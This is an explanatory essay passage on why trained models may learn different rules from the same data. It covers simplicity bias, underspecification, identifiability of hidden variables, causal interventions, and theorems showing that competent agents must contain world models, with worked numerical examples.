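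A simplified calculation shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose a network can output any mixture a·x₂ + b·x₁x₂, and training finds the mixture that fits the data with the smallest penalty a² + 50b², where b is penalized more because products of bits need larger weights. Any mixture with a + b = 1 fits the training data. The penalty is smallest at a = 0.98 and b = 0.02, so when x₁ is −1 the network outputs 0.96x₂, while the true answer is −x₂.

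The same bias gives the right answer if x₁ is irrelevant. The training data are consistent with both cases, but a single example with x₁ = −1 would distinguish them.

The paper also uses the bias to explain why networks fail on inputs longer than those in training. Suppose a network learns parity from strings of 100 positions, but only the first 40 vary. The parity of those 40 bits fits the data and has a lower degree than the parity of all 100, so a network biased toward low-degree functions would ignore everything after position 40.

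Rare variation may not be enough either. Lopez-Paz proposes that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that covers most examples and then memorise the exceptions. In his illustration, most training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, with a few cows on beaches and camels on grassland. A network can reach zero training error by classifying green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels, and memorising the few exceptions. It then misclassifies new pictures of cows on beaches.

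### Equal scores, different rules

If the data fit more than one rule, chance can also affect which rule a network learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and used the same examples, differing only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples.

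On ordinary test sentences, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On diagnostic sentence pairs that use the same words but swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A rule that answers "yes" whenever the words overlap does well on the ordinary test, so you can't tell from that test's score which copies rely on it.

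Alexander D'Amour and many colleagues at Google named the general problem underspecification in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour's group found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction.

In the standard epidemic model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and recovers after D days on average, so early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.45 and D = 4, so early data determine the growth rate but not β and D separately. The two epidemics later differ, with about 30% of the population infected at the peak of the first and about 12% at the peak of the second.

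These studies are old for the field, and few groups can afford to train a very large model a hundred times. Newer evidence comes from reward models, which are language models that score answers to train other models. Jacob Eisenstein, Chirag Nagpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that reward models with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons gave very different scores once another model was trained to maximise those scores. Training a model to score well on one reward model often didn't improve its score on another that had learned from the same data. Combining several reward models reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The combination helped more when the reward models had different pretraining seeds, not just different fine-tuning seeds.

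Choosing the candidate model with the highest likelihood doesn't reliably identify the true mechanism. Lopez-Paz cites work by Petar Veličković and others (2026) in which this method can select the model that is less accurate outside the training distribution.

### Side information about hidden causes

Extra variation can also resolve the ambiguity about hidden causes. In the exam marks example, mathematical ability m and verbal ability v were independent with equal variances, so the rotated abilities a = (m + v)/√2 and b = (v − m)/√2 were independent too. Suppose that in a second school m has a variance of 4 and v still has a variance of 1. There, a and b have a correlation of −0.6, so we can rule them out if we know that the true abilities are independent within each school.

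Some differences between schools don't help single out the mechanism. If the variance of both abilities were four times larger in the second school, a and b would still be independent in both schools. They would also be independent if the schools differed only in average ability, because shifting a rotated bell curve doesn't change its shape.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), by Ilyes Khemakhem, Diederik Kingma and others, turns this idea into a theorem that covers nonlinear mixing. The learner sees each observation x together with a side variable u, such as the school, the time or the experimental condition. The theorem requires the following:

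- Given u, the hidden variables z₁, …, z_n are independent, and each has a density proportional to Q_i(z_i) · exp(Σ_j λ_ij(u) T_ij(z_i)), where j runs from 1 to k. The side variable can change only the coefficients λ.
- The observation is f(z) plus noise, where f is one-to-one and the noise meets a mild technical condition.
- The functions T_ij are smooth enough and not redundant.
- There are nk + 1 values of u for which the nk differences λ(u_l) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent.

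For Gaussian variables, T consists of z and z², so k is 2, and the coefficients are the mean divided by the variance and −1 divided by twice the variance. With two hidden variables, the theorem requires 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 conditions. Five schools are enough if one is a baseline and the other four each differ from it in a single, different parameter (the mean of m, the mean of v, the variance of m or the variance of v). If the means are fixed at zero and only the variances change, k is 1 and three schools are enough, for example with variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4). Variances of (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9) would not work, because the differences between the schools' coefficients are all parallel.

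The proof resembles the argument about next-token models in which a reference token cancelled the scaling constants. Suppose two models, with hidden variables z and z′, give the same distribution of x for every u. The function that converts z to z′ is the same in every condition, so comparing each condition with the baseline u₀ cancels its effect on the densities. What remains is

(λ(u_l) − λ(u₀)) · T(z) = (λ′(u_l) − λ′(u₀)) · T′(z′) + constant.

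With nk independent equations of this kind, we can solve for T(z), which must be a linear function of T′(z′). Further smoothness conditions ensure that this linear function doesn't mix different hidden variables. When k is 1, the functions T must also be non-monotonic, which is why changes in the mean alone fail. If these conditions hold, each recovered variable corresponds to one true variable, and for Gaussians the two differ only by a shift and a rescaling.

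This recovers the latent variables from likelihood alone, which earlier methods for the same problem had not used. Premise 2 of Sutskever's argument comes closer to holding here, because every model of this form that matches the data in all five schools has the right abilities. But the theorem doesn't cover abilities that are correlated within a school, as real mathematical and verbal abilities probably are. It also requires an exact match, and a model with small errors in its distribution can still have large errors in its hidden variables.

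Ghosh and colleagues list other kinds of extra information that can restore identifiability, such as structure in time or several views of the same object. Restricting the function f also rules out some of the known counterexamples, but as of 2022 no one had shown that this fully guarantees identifiability. Without side information or such restrictions, choosing a more elaborate distribution for the hidden variables doesn't make the model identifiable.

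### Several environments over time

*TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) studies hidden variables that change over time under rules that differ between labelled environments, such as a car driving straight and a car turning. It builds on a theorem that if the rules differ in enough ways, a learner can recover the hidden variables up to reordering and a monotonic rescaling of each one. The paper adds a condition that is easier to check when a matrix W^(k) describes how the variables influence one another in environment k. For each hidden variable, the differences between its row in a baseline matrix and its row in each other matrix must be linearly independent.

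They focused mainly on gradual changes, such as a car easing into a turn, which they modeled as a weighted average of the matrices. After training only on the pure environments, their method recovered the time-varying weights with a correlation of up to 0.99.

This limits the number of environments. With two hidden variables, each row has two entries, so at most two differences can be independent, and the guarantee covers at most three matrices. With a fourth matrix, different weightings could produce the same average. Khemakhem's theorem has no such limit, because it identifies only the variables that generated the data, not how much each environment contributes. Fan and colleagues found that their method still worked with more matrices if only a few were active at any time.

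### Seeing a variable and setting it

Even if a learner observes every variable, the distribution may not reveal which variable causes which. Suppose X and Y are bits that each equal 1 with probability 0.5 and agree 90% of the time. X could be a coin flip that Y copies with 90% reliability, or Y could be the coin flip and X the copy. Both processes produce the same distribution, so a model with no excess loss could correspond to either.

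The processes respond differently to intervention. If an experimenter forces X to be 1, written do(X = 1), Y is 1 with probability 0.9 in the first process and 0.5 in the second. A predictor that learned P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 from observation would be right only about the first process.

The causal hierarchy theorem, due to Elias Bareinboim and others, generalises this example. For almost all causal models, observational data alone don't determine the answers to every question about interventions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that some attempts to adapt a model to new conditions involve a causal problem of this kind. For a classifier to keep working after someone changes how often each label occurs or how the features arise, the training data must determine whether labels cause features or features cause labels. Unlabelled examples from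 the new conditions can sometimes provide this information. For example, if changing Y also changes how often X is 1, then Y influences X.

Interventions can also identify hidden variables. Chandler Squires, Anna Seigal and colleagues studied the case in which the hidden variables influence one another linearly and the observations are linear mixtures of them. They proved in 2023 that one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the model, and that if even one variable lacks an intervention, different models can produce the same data. For the two abilities, this would mean one experiment that acts on mathematical ability and one that acts on verbal ability.

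### Agents that cope with many changes

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions after its environment has changed. The agent's utility depends on its decision and the environment. The changes are interventions that fix or transform individual variables, either with certainty or with some probability. The agent knows which intervention has taken place but can't retrain. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision.

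They prove that, for almost all such problems, the agent's decisions under all these interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the utility. If the regret is at most a small δ, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the reconstructed graph may lack some weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to work out decisions with low regret. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the idea as an induction in which the agent must know how the direct causes of the utility affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on upstream.

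The proof calculates probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent guesses the bit Y without seeing X or Y, and earns 1 if it is right. We want to find p, the probability that Y is 1 after do(X = 1), from the agent's guesses. We tell it that X will be set to 1, and that with probability 1 − q, Y will also be set to 0. Guessing 1 then wins with probability qp, and guessing 0 wins with probability 1 − qp. As q increases, an optimal agent switches from 0 to 1 when qp passes one half, so we can calculate p from the switching point, q = 1/(2p).

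If X causes Y, p is 0.9 and the agent switches at q = 0.56. If Y causes X, p is 0.5 and the agent never prefers 1. Repeating the procedure for do(X = 0), do(Y = 0) and do(Y = 1) gives the remaining probabilities and the direction of the causal link.

An agent with regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between q = 0.53 and q = 0.58, so we would estimate p to be between 0.86 and 0.95. With regret of up to 0.01, the estimate of p narrows to between 0.89 and 0.91. A cause that shifts the probability of Y only from 0.50 to 0.52 would be indistinguishable from estimation error if the regret were 0.05.

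The theorem makes a very strong assumption, that the agent is competent under every mixture of interventions on every variable, including variables it never observes. Applied directly to n binary variables, the procedure tests each variable under every combination of values of the other n − 1. This takes 4 interventions for two variables, 5,120 for ten and over 10 million for twenty, and each intervention needs several mixtures to find the switching point. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to still need some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

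Prediction is one of the tasks they cover, and when the utility is the negative log loss, the regret is the model's excess loss. Low loss on the training distribution therefore guarantees low regret only in the unchanged environment. That leaves both causal directions between X and Y possible. To settle the direction, a model would need low excess loss after each intervention.

The theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects the environment that determines its utility, such as controlling a robot, although Richens and Everitt expect it could be extended. It also excludes changes that no intervention describes, such as selecting which examples the agent sees. It covers only "almost all" of the remaining problems, which leaves out some finely balanced ones. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of the utility and not its average, an agent that maximises expected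 utility has no reason to know about it.

### Agents that achieve long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses an old dispute about whether capable agents need a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could come from interacting directly with the world, using the world itself as the best model.

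The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. In a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

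Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the agent with goals of their choice can estimate every transition probability P from its actions, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability 0.3, which is unknown to us. The robot can press a red button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or press a green button and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. A perfect agent therefore presses green for k = 2 and red for k = 3, and from this switch we can infer that the median number of openings is 3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can switch only at k = 2, 3 or 4. With more attempts, this range shrinks relative to the number of attempts. A goal with n attempts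 has depth 2n + 1.

The largest possible error for a transition with a probability of 0.5 is:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

If its goals are long enough, even a poor agent must have learned accurate probabilities for all but rare transitions. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.0045 even for a perfect agent. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may know nothing about the transition. Similarly, a rule that seldom applies has little effect on average loss.

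The theorem is surprising only because the agent outputs actions. A network trained to predict the next state, with low log loss on every state-action pair, is by definition a world model in this sense.

Because the extraction method is the same for every agent and environment, it avoids a problem with probes and alignment maps, where the information may come from the probe or map rather than the network. The result shows that the model can be recovered from the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan. A very large table of goals and actions would also satisfy the theorem.

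The result doesn't require every kind of causal knowledge either. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, that change together. An agent can achieve every goal if it knows the probability of each new pair, even if it doesn't know whether X influences Y or Y influences X. It must know the direction of influence if it has to cope with interventions on X.

### What less capable agents can avoid learning

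The theorem does not apply to an agent that considers only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect one-step agent put no limits on any transition probability. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability. When actions do differ, the agent has to know which one is most likely to reach the goal, but not how likely that action is to reach it.

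*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, but only for failure rates below one half. An agent that presses the red or green button by flipping a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, without needing to know anything about the door. The error bounds are also looser than for agents without randomness. At depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.2, the largest error for a probability of 0.5 is about 0.13, compared with 0.08.

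Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents without randomness. The goals in the 2025 proof combine a huge number of sequences, because three openings in ten tries can occur in 120 different orders. His goals offer a choice between two sequences, such as one opening or s failures in a row. When the door opens with probability 0.3, three failures in a row (0.34) are more likely than one opening, but four (0.24) are less likely. If the agent switches its choice between s = 3 and s = 4, the probability is therefore between 0.28 and 0.32. With longer sequences, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with 1/√n in the general bound.

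All these theorems require the agent to stay within its allowed failure rate on every goal in the set. Real agents may do well on average but fail at particular goals. An agent that is perfect on 95% of its goals and fails the rest has an average failure rate of 5%, but if the failures all concern the same transitions, its choices may contain no information about those transitions.

Richens and colleagues tested average competence in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps and extracted a world model from each. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error of the extracted probabilities was still only 0.034 at depth 50 for agents trained on 10,000 steps, compared with 0.157 for those trained on 500. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error for the 10,000-step agents only to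 0.031.

According to the appendix, these agents estimated the transition probabilities from their training steps and planned with the estimates. With 10,000 steps, an agent sees each state-action pair about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is off by about 0.03 on average. The extraction therefore seems to have recovered about as much as the agents had learned. But each agent was designed to contain a world model, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that capable agents must learn one even when they aren't designed to.

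*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that general agents can't perform uniformly well on all tasks, and that the 2025 theorem doesn't directly identify which transitions a given agent models accurately. It proposes certifying transitions one at a time. For each transition, it defines a specific set of goals and uses the agent's failure rate on them to bound the error in that transition's probability. It also focuses on small failure rates over short horizons, which are easier to check than competence at goals with a thousand steps.

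The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the state. Cifuentes extends it to agents that see only observations, even if every state looks the same, but he calls this result somewhat counterintuitive. It holds because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent can succeed by moving at random after its first choice, and may never find out that it has succeeded. He notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

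If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the guarantee no longer holds. Someone betting on the tosses of the dealer with the 90% coin can win as often as possible while believing that the tosses come from the rival dealer with the 86% coin, because any given sequence of tosses has the same probability under both dealers. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions such an agent must still have learned.
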